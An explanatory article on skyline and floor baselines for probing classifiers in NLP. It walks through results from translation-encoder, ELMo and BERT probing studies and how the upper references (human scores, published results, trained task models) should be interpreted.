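# Skyline baselines in probing studies: what a task-trained model says about a probe's accuracy

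## What a probe measures and why its accuracy needs reference points

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal vectors of a neural network to find out how well those vectors support predicting some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The network itself stays fixed. The method spread through natural language processing in the late 2010s, when networks trained end to end replaced systems whose parts engineers could inspect one by one, and researchers still apply it to large language models. A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret alone, so researchers compare it with a floor and a skyline. The floor is a lower reference, such as the accuracy of always guessing a word's most frequent tag. The skyline is an upper reference, usually the accuracy of a model trained directly on the property. It is commonly called an "upper bound", although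 a probe's accuracy can exceed it.

### The experiment, step by step

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, defines a notation for probing studies. The original model f maps an input x to an output y; it might label the sentiment of a text or translate it. Its developers train it on an original dataset D_O, and PERF(f, D_O) is its score on its own task. The researcher then freezes the weights of f, runs sentences from a second dataset, the probing dataset D_P, through it, and records the representation f_l(x), which is the vector that layer l computes. Annotators or automatic taggers have labeled D_P for the property z. The probe g learns to map f_l(x) to z on one part of D_P, and PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P) is its accuracy on the held-out part.

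A change in any of the four things inside those brackets can change the number. Belinkov supposes that the experiment gives 87.8, and nothing in the procedure shows whether that is high or low. Even a high score does not necessarily reflect well on f. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves the whole sentence, a flexible enough probe with enough labelled data can learn any task on top of it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post that accompanies their paper, compares this to a camera: one can train a network to classify the camera's pictures, but nobody concludes that the camera has learned to classify images.

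### Translation encoders and the tags

Much of the work on skylines for probes concerns neural machine translation. The systems studied have an encoder, which computes a vector for each word of the source sentence, and a decoder, which produces the target sentence word by word. For each new target word, an attention mechanism takes a weighted average of the encoder's vectors. The encoder is a stack of recurrent layers (LSTMs), each of which carries a running state along the sentence. Layer 0 is the word embedding, which is the same wherever the word occurs. From layer 1 up, a word's vector also depends on the words to its left, or on the words on both sides if the encoder is bidirectional.

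Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, trained translation systems on parallel text without any tags. They then froze the systems, extracted a vector for every word and trained a classifier to predict each word's tag from its vector alone. Any information about context that the classifier used therefore had to be in that vector already.

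The tags are of several sorts. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019), in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, annotate an English sentence and its German translation like this:

| English | Part of speech | Semantic tag | German | Morphological tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | NP | PER | Obama | nn.nom.sg.neut |
| receives | VBZ | ENS | empfängt | vvfin.3.sg.pres.ind |
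| Netanyahu | NP | PER | Netanyahu | ne.nom.sg.* |
| in | IN | REL | in | appr.– |
| the | DT | DEF | der | art.dat.sg.fem |
| capital | NN | REL | Hauptstadt | nn.dat.sg.fem |
| of | IN | REL | der | art.gen.pl.* |
| USA | NP | GEO | USA | ne.gen.pl.* |

A part-of-speech tag gives a word's grammatical class, and all three names are proper nouns (NP). The semantic tags separate persons (PER) from geopolitical entities (GEO), and ENS marks an event in the simple present. A morphological tag describes a word's form. The tag for "empfängt" marks it as a finite verb in the third person singular present indicative.

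Semantic tags can also differ between two uses of a word that have the same part of speech. Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, give the pair "Sarah bought herself a book" and "Sarah herself bought a book". The semantic tag of "herself" is reflexive in the first sentence and emphatic in the second. A translator into Spanish needs this distinction, because "herself" becomes *se* in the first and *misma* in the second.

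### Two majority floors and two verdicts

The simplest floor ignores the input and assigns every word the most common tag in the training data, the global majority tag. If that tag were NN, this rule would get one word in eight right in the sentence above. A much stronger rule assigns each word the tag it had most often in training and uses the global majority tag for unseen words. It must fail on one of the two uses of "herself", but it does very well overall because most words in English text have one dominant tag.

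Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues trained four-layer, one-directional encoders on two million English sentences from United Nations documents, with translations into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. They then probed every layer for part of speech and for semantic tags. The encoder rows below are averages over the five target languages.

| Source of the prediction | Part of speech (%) | Semantic tags (%) |
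|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag per word | 91.95 | 82.00 |
| Probe on static word embeddings | 87.06 | 81.11 |
| Probe on encoder layer 0 | 87.9 | 81.8 |
| Probe on encoder layer 1 | 92.0 | 87.8 |
| Probe on encoder layer 2 | 91.7 | 87.4 |
| Probe on encoder layer 3 | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| Probe on encoder layer 4 | 91.9 | 88.2 |

A part-of-speech accuracy of 92% is about the same as the per-word floor of 91.95%, which a lookup table can reach. Bidirectional encoders score only slightly higher, at 92.8 to 93.3% on layers 1 to 4. Earlier studies that used a global majority floor reported clear gains because that floor is much easier to beat. The semantic scores are lower than the part-of-speech scores but exceed their own floor by five to six points. A reader who compares raw accuracies would conclude that the translation encoder supports part of speech better than lexical semantics, but subtracting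 the floors reverses that conclusion.

The encoder may still contribute something, even though the probe only ties with the lookup table. The probe is four points worse than the table at layer 0 and makes up the difference at layer 1, presumably with information from the context. Part of the initial gap may come from vocabulary. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) restricted their lookup table to the 50,000 words that their encoders could represent, and the layer-0 probes and the table both scored about 90%. If the table in the United Nations study covered rare words that the encoder treated as unknown, then the probe lost points on rare words and regained them on ambiguous ones. Comparing the errors word by word would show this, while overall accuracy can miss it.

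Floors also differ between languages. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues probed character-based translation encoders for morphological tags and report accuracies of 88.2% for French and 80.5% for German. The per-word majority floors are 84.7% for French and 68.3% for German, so the French probe has the higher accuracy but beats its floor by only 3.5 points, compared with 12.2 for German.

The original model's score on its own task does not help to calibrate the probe. Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues trained an encoder-decoder to reproduce English sentences instead of translating them. It did this nearly perfectly (96.6 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference text), but the probe on its fourth layer reached only 86.9% accuracy in predicting part of speech, well below the lookup table.

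### Static embeddings and untrained encoders

Another kind of floor keeps the probe but replaces the representation with a simpler one. The static embeddings in the table are an example. They assign each word one fixed vector, learned by a standard unsupervised method from the English side of the same parallel text, and they show how well a probe can do with general-purpose word vectors and no sentence context. This floor is easy to beat here. Layer 1 scores five points above it on part of speech, but that gain disappears when layer 1 is compared with the lookup table instead.

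Untrained encoders are harder to beat than the lookup table. For this baseline, researchers build the network, leave its weights at their random starting values and train the probe on its output vectors. Zhang and Bowman did this with two random initialisations and obtained 93.7% and 93.8% on part of speech, compared with 89.9% for the lookup table and about 96% for their best translation encoders. On these figures, an untrained encoder achieves roughly two thirds of the translation encoders' gain over the lookup table.

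Random weights can help a tagger because even an untrained recurrent network mixes traces of the neighbouring words into each vector, and a probe with plenty of labelled data can memorise which configurations of words go with which tags. Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by cutting the probe's training data to 1%, which leaves little to memorise from. The untrained encoder then fell to 74.5%, below the lookup table at 81.8%, while a translation encoder trained on five million sentence pairs still gave 92.9%. They also trained probes to name a neighbouring word from a single vector, and the untrained encoders beat all the trained ones. The trained encoders thus gave better tags with less exact information about the neighbours, which is fairly good evidence that training adds something other than a record of nearby words. The untrained encoder's accuracy also depends on how much labelled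 data the probe gets, so a margin over it is meaningless without that amount.

### Control tasks and selectivity

The floors so far vary the input to the probe or do without a probe. Hewitt and Liang vary the labels. For each word in the vocabulary they draw a part-of-speech tag at random and give every occurrence of the word that tag. "Walk" might become a preposition, once and for all. They draw from the real distribution of tags, so that each label stays about as common as before. No original model can have prepared its vectors for such labels, and the probe can get them right only if it recognises the word and memorises its arbitrary tag. This is a control task. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If D_Rand is the probing dataset with the random labels, then in Belinkov's notation

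SEL = PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P) − PERF(g, f, D_O, D_Rand).

Hewitt and Liang applied this to the first layer of ELMo, a bidirectional language model from 2018. A linear probe reached 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The extra tenth of a point on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, because the larger probe can memorise almost any assignment of tags to words. Dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting, did not help such probes much. Many published probes are of this type, including the one in the United Nations study, which had a hidden layer of 500 units and used dropout.

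Selectivity can also suggest that training mattered when trained and untrained encoders give nearly the same accuracy. With the hidden-layer probe, ELMo's second layer scored 97.0% on part of speech and an untrained encoder scored 97.1%, but their selectivities were 8.8 and 1.6. The probe on ELMo's layer did as well despite having less access to word identity, so Hewitt and Liang infer that it must have relied on something ELMo acquired in training.

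A control task is supposed to measure the probe alone, but accuracy on it also depends on the representation. The same linear probe's control accuracy works out at 75.7% on the untrained encoder, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had this problem with a probe that uses prompts in place of a separate classifier. The probe scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that in a control task "love" is always a noun or always a verb, and the best possible solver is a pure memoriser. That objection seems right, and it means a probe may have high selectivity and still exploit some shortcut other than word identity.

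One such shortcut is the immediate context. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, found that a probe on a single word vector from the language model BERT could identify the next word 62.3% of the time, out of a vocabulary of 8,282. A probe might therefore work out the tag from the neighbouring words without finding any grammar in the vector. They argue that no existing floor rules this out, not even the untrained encoder, because a trained network might simply compress the context into a form that is easier for the probe to use. This argument weakens the claim that a representation contains linguistic structure, but it doesn't affect the more modest claim that a given probe predicts the tag more easily from one vector than from another, which is all that most comparisons need.

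A control should fit the shortcut that a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a language model's written-out reasoning will work when the experimenter patches them in. Earlier states work more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, with an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B (chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1).

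### What the floors leave open

The references so far help to show how much of a probe's score is easy to reach, but not how far the score is from the best attainable accuracy. On semantic tags, layer 4 of the United Nations translation encoders scores 6.2 points above the lookup table. If the best attainable accuracy were 89%, those 6.2 points would be nearly all of the possible gain over the table; if it were 98%, they would be about two fifths. The upper reference can't simply be 100%, because annotators make mistakes and any tagger has a limited architecture and a limited number of labelled sentences to learn from. Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues therefore trained another model directly on the tags as an upper reference for the probe's score.

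## Kinds of upper reference: human scores, published results and trained task models

Belinkov describes a skyline as a reference for how far a probe's accuracy is from the possible performance on mapping the input x to the property z. Unlike the probe, a skyline may learn its own features from the sentence x, so it can use information that the original model has discarded. This definition does not specify how to estimate the possible performance. Researchers have used estimates of human performance, the best published result, or the score of a model they trained to predict the property, and these measure different quantities.

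The names vary too. In the United Nations study, Belinkov and colleagues call one model an "upper bound" in a table and an "oracle" in the discussion, although "oracle" elsewhere often means a system with access to the correct answers. *On the Linguistic Representational Power*, also by Belinkov and colleagues, lists its skylines in table rows headed "Baselines". A reader therefore has to check how each study obtained its number.

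### Human performance

*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) gives an upper reference for each of ten probing tasks. Its encoders compress a sentence into one vector, from which the probe predicts a property of the sentence, such as the tense of its main verb. Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, all from books. The results table labels the upper references "Hum. Eval.", but people performed only three of the ten tasks.

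For sentence length and word content, the bound is assumed to be 100% because a patient annotator could always find the right answer. Five other tasks take their labels from an automatic parser. One linguistically trained author checked 200 test sentences for each of these tasks, and the bound is the share that the parser had annotated correctly. In the last three tasks, the researchers altered some sentences, for example by swapping two adjacent words, and the probe has to identify the altered ones. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, judged 1,000 sentences from each of these tasks as acceptable or not, and the bound is the accuracy of their majority vote.

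The table lists these bounds alongside the best probe result across nine translation encoders and the best across three "Seq2Tree" encoders, which learned to produce parse trees.

| What the probe predicts | Source of the bound | Bound (%) | Translation encoders (%) | Seq2Tree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length, in six bins | Argument | 100 | 89.6 | 96.5 |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | Argument | 100 | 58.3 | 14.0 |
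| Depth of the parse tree | Parser check | 84.0 | 52.3 | 63.8 |
| Sequence of top constituents | Parser check | 84.0 | 82.5 | 89.6 |
| Tense of the main verb | Parser check | 85.0 | 90.5 | 91.5 |
| Number of the subject | Parser check | 88.0 | 91.4 | 95.1 |
| Number of the object | Parser check | 86.5 | 89.7 | 95.1 |
| Whether two adjacent words are swapped | Crowd vote | 98.0 | 73.7 | 83.6 |
| Whether a noun or verb is replaced | Crowd vote | 81.2 | 73.4 | 73.5 |
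| Whether two clauses are swapped | Crowd vote | 85.0 | 76.2 | 73.8 |

Probes exceed the bound on four of the five tasks with parser labels. Seq2Tree does so on all four, and Conneau and colleagues argue convincingly that it learned to reproduce the parser's errors because it trained on output from the same parser that labelled the probing data. The translation encoders were not trained on parses, yet they exceed the bound on three tasks. Even a plain average of word vectors, which ignores word order, reaches 89.1% on tense.

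Part of the reason is that the parser check measures label noise, the share of wrong labels in the answer key. If 15% of the tense labels are wrong, a person who always gives the true tense will score 85% against them. A probe trained on 100,000 of the parser's labels can score higher by learning the parser's regular mistakes. Tense is also easy to guess, because in 95.2% of the test sentences the labelled tense is the most common tense in the sentence. A rule that counted tensed verbs, using the parser's own word tags, would therefore beat the "human" bound by ten points.

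The check also covered only 200 sentences, so a measured share of 85% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80 to 90%. The averaged word vectors fall inside that interval, and the best translation encoder lies at its edge. On subject and object number, the intervals reach about 92% and 91%, which covers the translation encoders but not Seq2Tree's 95.1%. Sampling error could therefore explain most of the translation encoders' gains over the bound, but Seq2Tree's lead on the number tasks needs another explanation, such as the copied errors.

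No probe exceeds the human bounds from the crowd vote, but nothing guarantees that a model can't. The answer key in these tasks is correct by construction because it records which sentences the researchers altered, but an altered sentence can still be perfectly good. In one example, "cork" became "onion", and the sentence then described someone pulling out "the large round onion". Readers can't detect such a change, so the human score is below 100%. A model might still detect it from statistical traces that people don't notice. People and probes can also make quite different errors. On the task with replaced words, people judged 62% of the sentences to be intact when 48% were, whereas a probe on an untrained encoder called 83% of them modified.

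The crowd vote is also less robust where it rests on only a few judgements per sentence. The researchers kept only judgements from workers who had rated at least ten control sentences with 90% accuracy or better. That left an average of 12 judgements per sentence for swapped words, but only 2.5 for replaced words and 2.9 for swapped clauses.

Annotator agreement compares two people's answers with each other, so it needs no answer key. Two annotators who are each right 95% of the time on a two-way choice, with independent errors, agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the items, which is below either one's accuracy. If they share a misconception, they may agree more often than they are right. Conneau and colleagues used agreement only to select control sentences. Two of them annotated 200 sentences per task without seeing the answers, and the team kept the sentences on which the two agreed.

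Label noise affects word-level probes too. The semantic tags in the United Nations study distinguish an "and" that joins words from an "and" that joins clauses. Belinkov and colleagues looked at the first three test cases where the answer key gave the word-joining tag, the layer 1 probe agreed and the layer 4 probe did not. In two of the three, the "and" clearly joined clauses or sentences, so the layer 4 probe lost points for correct answers. A skyline scored on the same test set would also lose points for correct answers.

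Even a careful human score is a loosely controlled comparison, because a person reads the whole sentence and has years of experience with the language, while the probe has one vector and a fixed set of labelled examples. On tree depth, the best translation encoder scores 32 points below the human bound. That gap could come from information missing in the vector, a probe too weak to extract it, or too few examples, and the human score does not help separate these causes.

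### Published results

A published score is the easiest skyline to obtain, because the researcher only has to look it up. It estimates what one specialised system achieved with its own training data, design and tuning.

In a 2017 study of morphology, Belinkov and colleagues probed Arabic translation encoders and, in a footnote, compared the results with MADAMIRA, a dedicated tagger that reaches 95.1% on part of speech and 84.1% on full morphological tags. They concluded that their scores were "not far below" MADAMIRA's and that translation models learn quite good representations. This is fair for an Arabic–English system that builds word vectors from characters, where the probe scored 93.66% on part of speech and 81.66% on morphology. With ordinary word vectors, it scored 80.31% and 67.66%, about 15 and 16 points below the tagger.

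The part-of-speech figures here are for hand-annotated text. The same study also reports 95.35% accuracy for the character-based probe on the translation corpus, but that figure measures agreement with MADAMIRA, which produced the corpus's labels and would score 100% against them by construction. It therefore doesn't show that the probe was more accurate than MADAMIRA, whose 95.1% measures agreement with human annotators. Only the probe's score on hand-annotated text is comparable with that 95.1%, and there the researchers followed the data splits in MADAMIRA's manual, which removes one common source of mismatch.

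*On the Linguistic Representational Power* relies on published scores for two tasks. One is supertagging in combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), where each tag describes how a word combines with its neighbours. The "in" of "in the capital" has the tag PP/NP, because it takes a noun phrase on its right and forms a prepositional phrase. There are 1,272 such tags in the English data. The probe scored 91.9%, compared with 93.1% for a supertagger that Xu, Auli and Clark published in 2015. On semantic tags the probe scored 93.4%, compared with 95.2% for a tagger by Bjerva, Plank and Bos from 2016. (The running text gives the probe 91.4% instead of 93.4%, which would double the gap.)

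Belinkov and colleagues trained their own task models for part of speech and morphology. They explain that good taggers for these properties are freely available, so they could label the translation system's training text automatically and train a task model on it. No comparable free tools existed for CCG or semantic tags, so they had only the annotated datasets and "resorted to" published numbers. They give no skyline for relations between pairs of words, such as subject and verb, because it was not clear to them how to train an encoder-decoder to label such pairs, particularly in the semantic data, where one word can depend on several others.

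A probe's gap can depend on which publication supplies the upper reference. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) reports a best earlier CCG score of 94.7% on the same treebank. Using that score widens the translation probe's gap from 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Liu and colleagues trained linear probes on the frozen vectors of several pretrained language models, including ELMo and BERT. For each task, they compared the best probe with the best published system that did not use such vectors. Not all the scores are accuracies, but both scores in each row use the same measure.

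| Task | Best linear probe | Original model | Best published score without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 84.44 | BERT (large) | 91.38 |
| Semantic tags | 94.18 | ELMo (4-layer) | 95.15 |
| Part of speech, Penn Treebank | 97.31 | ELMo (4-layer) | 97.96 |
| CCG supertags | 94.28 | BERT (large) | 94.7 |
| Grammatical errors | 46.46 | BERT (large) | 39.83 |
| Prepositions: semantic role | 79.61 | BERT (base) | 66.89 |
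| Prepositions: function | 90.13 | BERT (large) | 78.29 |

On the last three tasks, a linear classifier on frozen vectors beats complete, purpose-built systems by 7 to 13 points. BERT was pretrained on about 3.3 billion words and word pieces, whereas the earlier systems had no such pretraining. The published score still shows how much of a specialised system's work a pretrained model can replace, but here it does not limit what a probe can reach.

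Differences in data can thus favour either side. The translation encoders behind the CCG result were trained on about 2.5 million sentence pairs before the probe was trained on 41,586 sentences with CCG tags, whereas a supertagger trained only on such a treebank has had far less text. Differences in architecture mostly favour the published system, which was tuned for the task and became the reference because it outperformed its competitors, while the probe is deliberately simple. The probe also predicts each tag from one word's vector, while a dedicated tagger can use the neighbouring words directly and may also use its earlier predictions. A gap of one or two points combines all these differences, and no one can tell from the two scores how much each contributes.

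### A task model trained for the comparison

Researchers can remove some of these differences by training the skyline themselves, as they did with a parser in a 2016 study of translation encoders. For the United Nations encoders, Belinkov and colleagues later trained a task model called Word2Tag. It is an encoder-decoder like the translation systems, but given "Sarah bought herself a book", its decoder produces five tags, one after another, instead of Spanish words. During training, tagging errors change the encoder's weights as well as the decoder's, so the encoder's vectors adapt to tagging, unlike the frozen vectors that the probe receives.

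The paper describes Word2Tag as a simulation of what a translation-style model can achieve when it is trained directly to predict the tags. Word2Tag reached 95.55% on part of speech and 91.41% on semantic tags. The probes on the one-directional translation encoders reached about 92% and 88%, roughly 3.6 and 3.2 points lower. Although these gaps are similar, the paper draws different conclusions from them. It describes the part-of-speech probes as "far below" the upper bound and only on a par with the per-word lookup table. It notes that the semantic-tag probes are also below the upper bound, but concludes that the representations contain useful information.

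The floors justify the difference. One way to combine the two references is to ask how much of the distance from floor to skyline the probe covers:

(probe − floor) / (skyline − floor).

For part of speech, where the best layer scores 92.0%, this gives (92.0 − 91.95) / (95.55 − 91.95), or about 1%. For semantic tags it gives (88.2 − 82.0) / (91.41 − 82.0), or about 66%. With the translation encoder's representations, this probe therefore achieves about two thirds of Word2Tag's improvement over the lookup table on semantic tags, and almost none of it on part of speech.

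These percentages depend on which skyline is used. With the published 95.2% in place of Word2Tag's 91.41%, the semantic figure falls from 66% to 47%. Word2Tag's score is not the best attainable on this task, since the published tagger exceeds it, as do some later probes on other translation encoders. An encoder-decoder is a slightly awkward tagger because its architecture doesn't force it to produce exactly one tag per word. It may skip a word and misalign the tags that follow, which cannot happen with a classifier that labels each word separately.

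Word2Tag also has advantages over the probe that are unrelated to translation. Its attention mechanism can use the vectors of all the words in the sentence, whereas a one-directional translation encoder's vector for a word contains no information about the words to its right. Some of the three-point gap may therefore come from right context, and that part would remain even if translation were the perfect preparation for tagging. The decoder can also use the tags it has already produced, which helps when one tag constrains the next, as a determiner tag constrains the tag of the following word.

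Liu and colleagues built a different kind of trained reference that avoids the question of what the original model was trained for. They kept the frozen ELMo vectors as input but replaced the linear probe with a two-layer bidirectional LSTM followed by a hidden layer of 1,024 units, to "estimate an upper bound on performance for our probing setup". This estimates how much a large network can extract from the vectors when it processes the whole sentence. It is not a skyline in Belinkov's sense, because it still starts from the original model's vectors.

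One of their tasks asks for the type of phrase three levels above a word in the parse tree. The linear probe scored 67.50, a probe with one hidden layer 78.80, and the large network 90.38. The large network therefore recovered most of what the linear probe missed from ELMo's vectors for the sentence, so a low linear score would be poor evidence that ELMo had discarded that information. On grammatical errors, the linear probe scored 29.37, about ten points below the published 39.83, but adding one hidden layer raised the score to 47.45. Whether the same frozen model falls well below or well above the published skyline thus depends on the probe. A smaller LSTM probe scored 48.90 on this task, higher than the large network's 48.34, which was supposed to be an upper bound. The half-point difference may be chance variation in training, but it shows that a larger network does not automatically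 give an upper bound.

Word2Tag also probably learned from much less text than the translation encoders. It seems to have trained only on the tagged sets, which contain 38,000 sentences for part of speech and 42,500 for semantic tags, while the translation encoders had already processed two million English sentences. More tagged text might have raised the skyline. With an encoder of the same design trained on 200,000 sentence pairs instead of two million, the fourth-layer probes drop to between 87.4 and 90.0% on part of speech and between 85.0 and 86.1% on semantic tags. The gap between the skyline and the probes therefore depends on how much data the researchers chose, or happened to have, for each.

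## Training the task model and the probe on the same labelled sentences

Training the task model and the probe on the same data can make the comparison fairer. But the original model and the probe learn from different datasets, so "the same data" can mean three things, and the comparison measures something different in each case.

A researcher can train the task model on the same labelled sentences as the probe, as Belinkov and colleagues seem to have done with Word2Tag. The comparison then shows whether someone who has only these labels would get better results starting from the frozen representations or from raw text. It does not isolate the effect of translation training, because the translation model and the task model are trained on different amounts of text.

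A researcher can instead add labels to the original model's training text, then train one network to translate the sentences and another to tag them. Because both networks train on the same text, comparing them shows how the choice of task changes the encoder. The labels usually come from an automatic tool, as they did for part of speech and morphology in *On the Linguistic Representational Power*, although the data there did not match completely.

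Finally, the task model and the probe may share only a test set, as when the skyline is a published score. The gap then shows how far the probe's accuracy is from what someone has achieved by any method, but not why the two differ.

### A parser as the upper bound for translation encoders

Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, matched the labelled sentences exactly and the underlying text in part. To test whether a translation encoder learns the grammar of its source sentences, they trained one system to translate English into French and another to translate English into German, each on four million sentence pairs. For the upper bound, they trained the same kind of encoder-decoder, which they call E2P, to turn an English sentence into its parse tree, written as a string. "They sleep" becomes something like (S (NP PRP )NP (VP VBP )VP )S. The lower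 bounds are two autoencoders, one that reproduces English sentences and one that reproduces English sentences with their words scrambled. None of the networks has an attention mechanism, so the encoder has to summarise the whole sentence in its final state.

To probe the translation encoders and the autoencoders, Shi and colleagues discarded each decoder, froze the encoder and attached a new decoder with random starting weights. They trained the new decoder to produce parse trees, using the same 8.16 million parsed sentences as for E2P. The new decoder is a probe, though an unusually powerful one. All the parsing decoders thus learn from the same trees, but only E2P's encoder is also trained on them.

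The test set is section 23 of the Wall Street Journal treebank, which contains 2,416 hand-parsed newspaper sentences. The measure is labelled F1, the harmonic mean of the share of predicted phrases that are correct and the share of reference phrases that the system finds. A predicted phrase is correct if it covers the same words and has the same label as a reference phrase.

| What the encoder learned to produce | F1 on the system's own scorable trees | Scorable trees | F1 on 569 shared trees | Part-of-speech accuracy on shared trees (%) |
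|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse trees (E2P) | 89.61 | 2,362 | 93.76 | 96.00 |
| German | 80.34 | 974 | 85.36 | 85.30 |
| French | 79.27 | 1,093 | 86.62 | 87.09 |
| The same English sentence | 59.35 | 796 | 70.91 | 68.03 |
| The same scrambled sentence | 46.64 | 818 | 58.67 | 54.32 |

The standard scoring program accepts a tree only if it has as many leaves as the sentence has words. Without attention, the new decoders often produce too many or too few leaves, especially for long sentences. The first column of scores therefore covers 98% of the test sentences for E2P but only 40% for the German encoder. The excluded sentences are probably among the harder ones, which inflates the scores of the translation encoders and the autoencoders.

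The 569 shared trees come from sentences for which all five systems produced a scorable tree, so those scores are directly comparable. The French encoder scores higher than the German one on these sentences, which suggests that the German encoder's one-point lead in the first column was due to the choice of sentences. But the shared sentences average 12.5 words, compared with 23.5 for the whole section, so they show little about long sentences.

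Shi and colleagues also report tree edit distance, the number of nodes that must be inserted, deleted or renamed to turn the predicted tree into the correct one, for nearly all the test sentences. The average is 11.5 edits for E2P, 17.1 for the German translation encoder, 17.8 for the French one, 31.3 for the plain autoencoder and 34.4 for the scrambled one. With the plain autoencoder as the floor, the translation encoders close between 62% and 72% of the gap between floor and skyline on every measure, including part of speech. This range is surprisingly stable, given how much the set of sentences changes between measures.

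### What a rise and a drop mean

Shi and colleagues interpret the differences between scores rather than the scores themselves, because a non-linear decoder trained on millions of trees can raise all the scores. They take a score above the lower bounds to indicate that the encoder has learned syntactic information, and a score below the upper bound to show that it has lost some.

The claim about the rise is reasonable, but the claim about the drop is too strong. The plain autoencoder reproduces sentences with a BLEU score of 89, so its vector must contain almost the whole sentence. Someone could reconstruct the sentence and run an ordinary parser on it. Shi and colleagues mention this possibility but set it aside, because they want to know whether the vectors themselves are organised by syntax. Yet the new decoder gets only 59 F1 from the autoencoder's vectors. A drop may therefore mean that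 the information is present in a form the decoder didn't learn to use, which could partly explain the seven or eight points that the translation encoders lose on the shared trees.

Some of the drop may also come from differences in training data and training length. E2P's encoder learned from all 8.16 million sentences, including Wall Street Journal articles like those in the test set. The translation encoders learned from about half as many sentences, presumably none from that newspaper. Shi and colleagues also trained E2P for 15 passes over its data, but the translation systems for only eight. These differences favour the skyline, and giving every decoder the same labelled trees does not correct for them.

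The size of the drop depends heavily on the property. Shi and colleagues also trained logistic regressions on the states of all five encoders, including E2P's, to predict simpler properties. With 9,000 training sentences, the regressions predict whether a sentence is active or passive, and whether its tense is past, with about 95% accuracy from both E2P and the translation encoders. The translation encoders therefore essentially match the skyline on these two properties, while the autoencoders do about as well as always guessing the more common answer.

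For whole trees, much of the gap comes from "sense confusion", in which the head word of a phrase gets the wrong part of speech. In one example, the decoder tags "beyond" as an adverb instead of a preposition, and the tree loses a prepositional phrase. Trees from the French encoder contain more than 16 times as many bracket errors of this type as E2P's trees, but only one to three times as many of every other type. By the published ratios, sense confusion accounts for about half of the additional errors.

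### Labels from another parser

Only 162,000 of the 8.16 million training sentences, about 2%, have trees that people made or checked. Shi and colleagues produced the other trees by running the Charniak-Johnson parser over eight million English sentences from the translation corpora. Training on these trees rewards E2P for agreeing with that parser even where the parser is wrong.

E2P is trained on the Charniak-Johnson parser's output but scored against the hand-made trees in section 23, so the parser's accuracy loosely limits the skyline. The parser scores 92.1 F1 on that section, and a perfect imitation would too. E2P reaches 89.6. Better training could presumably close some of the 2.5-point gap, but to score much above 92.1, E2P would have to correctly parse constructions that are mostly mislabelled in its training data.

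A network trained on a parser's output can score slightly higher than the parser. Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues (2014), in *Grammar as a Foreign Language*, developed the method that Shi and colleagues followed. They trained a network without attention on about seven million sentences, nearly all parsed by the BerkeleyParser, and it scored 90.5, compared with the parser's 90.4. They then parsed a larger collection with two parsers and kept the roughly 11 million sentences for which both gave the same tree. A network with attention, trained on these and 90,000 hand-parsed sentences, scored 92.5. Some of that gain may come from attention, but the selection also matters, because a tree on which two parsers agree is more likely to be correct. Shi and colleagues used one parser and did not filter sentences this way.

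When a tagging tool produces the test labels, the skyline measures how closely the task model imitates the tool. Suppose the tool is right on 92% of words and the task model gives the same label as the tool on 98%. The model will score 98% on this test set, but its accuracy against human labels could be anywhere from 90% to 94%. The skyline can therefore approach 100% despite the tool's errors, and the gap between probe and skyline partly reflects how well each has learned the tool's regular errors.

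Labels from two different tools can also disagree. A footnote in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that a second automatic procedure reproduces Conneau and colleagues' published labels for tense, subject number and object number with only 88 to 89% accuracy. A task model that perfectly imitated one procedure would therefore lose 11 or 12 points when tested against the other's labels, even if it had nothing left to learn about tense or number.

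### Why a task model needs more labels than a probe

A learning curve plots a model's test error or accuracy against the number of training examples. The accuracy of a task model trained from scratch often starts low and keeps rising over many examples, because the model has to learn everything from the labelled sentences, including which words behave alike, how context changes them, and how all this relates to the tags. A probe has less to learn because the original model has already learned some of this. With a few thousand labelled sentences, the task model may still be near the low end of its accuracy curve, so its score would be a weak skyline.

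The parsing experiments show how large this effect can be. When Vinyals and colleagues trained their network without attention on 40,000 hand-parsed sentences, it scored below 70 F1, at least 20 points lower than with seven million automatically parsed ones. If Shi and colleagues had trained their skyline on 40,000 sentences, it might have scored ten points below the translation encoders it was supposed to bound. However, the new decoders on those encoders were trained on 8.16 million trees and might also have done badly with 40,000. The network's design also matters, since a network with attention reached 88.3 F1 on the same 40,000 sentences.

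Many probes train on little data. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) cites recent studies in which a few hundred examples were enough to train probes on a language model's activations. A task model trained from random weights on only the same examples is unlikely to be a useful upper reference. Its training may also be unstable. *Morphology classification for galaxies in the Kilo Degree Survey* (2026) reports that training from scratch on galaxy images with few labels was highly unstable and inaccurate.

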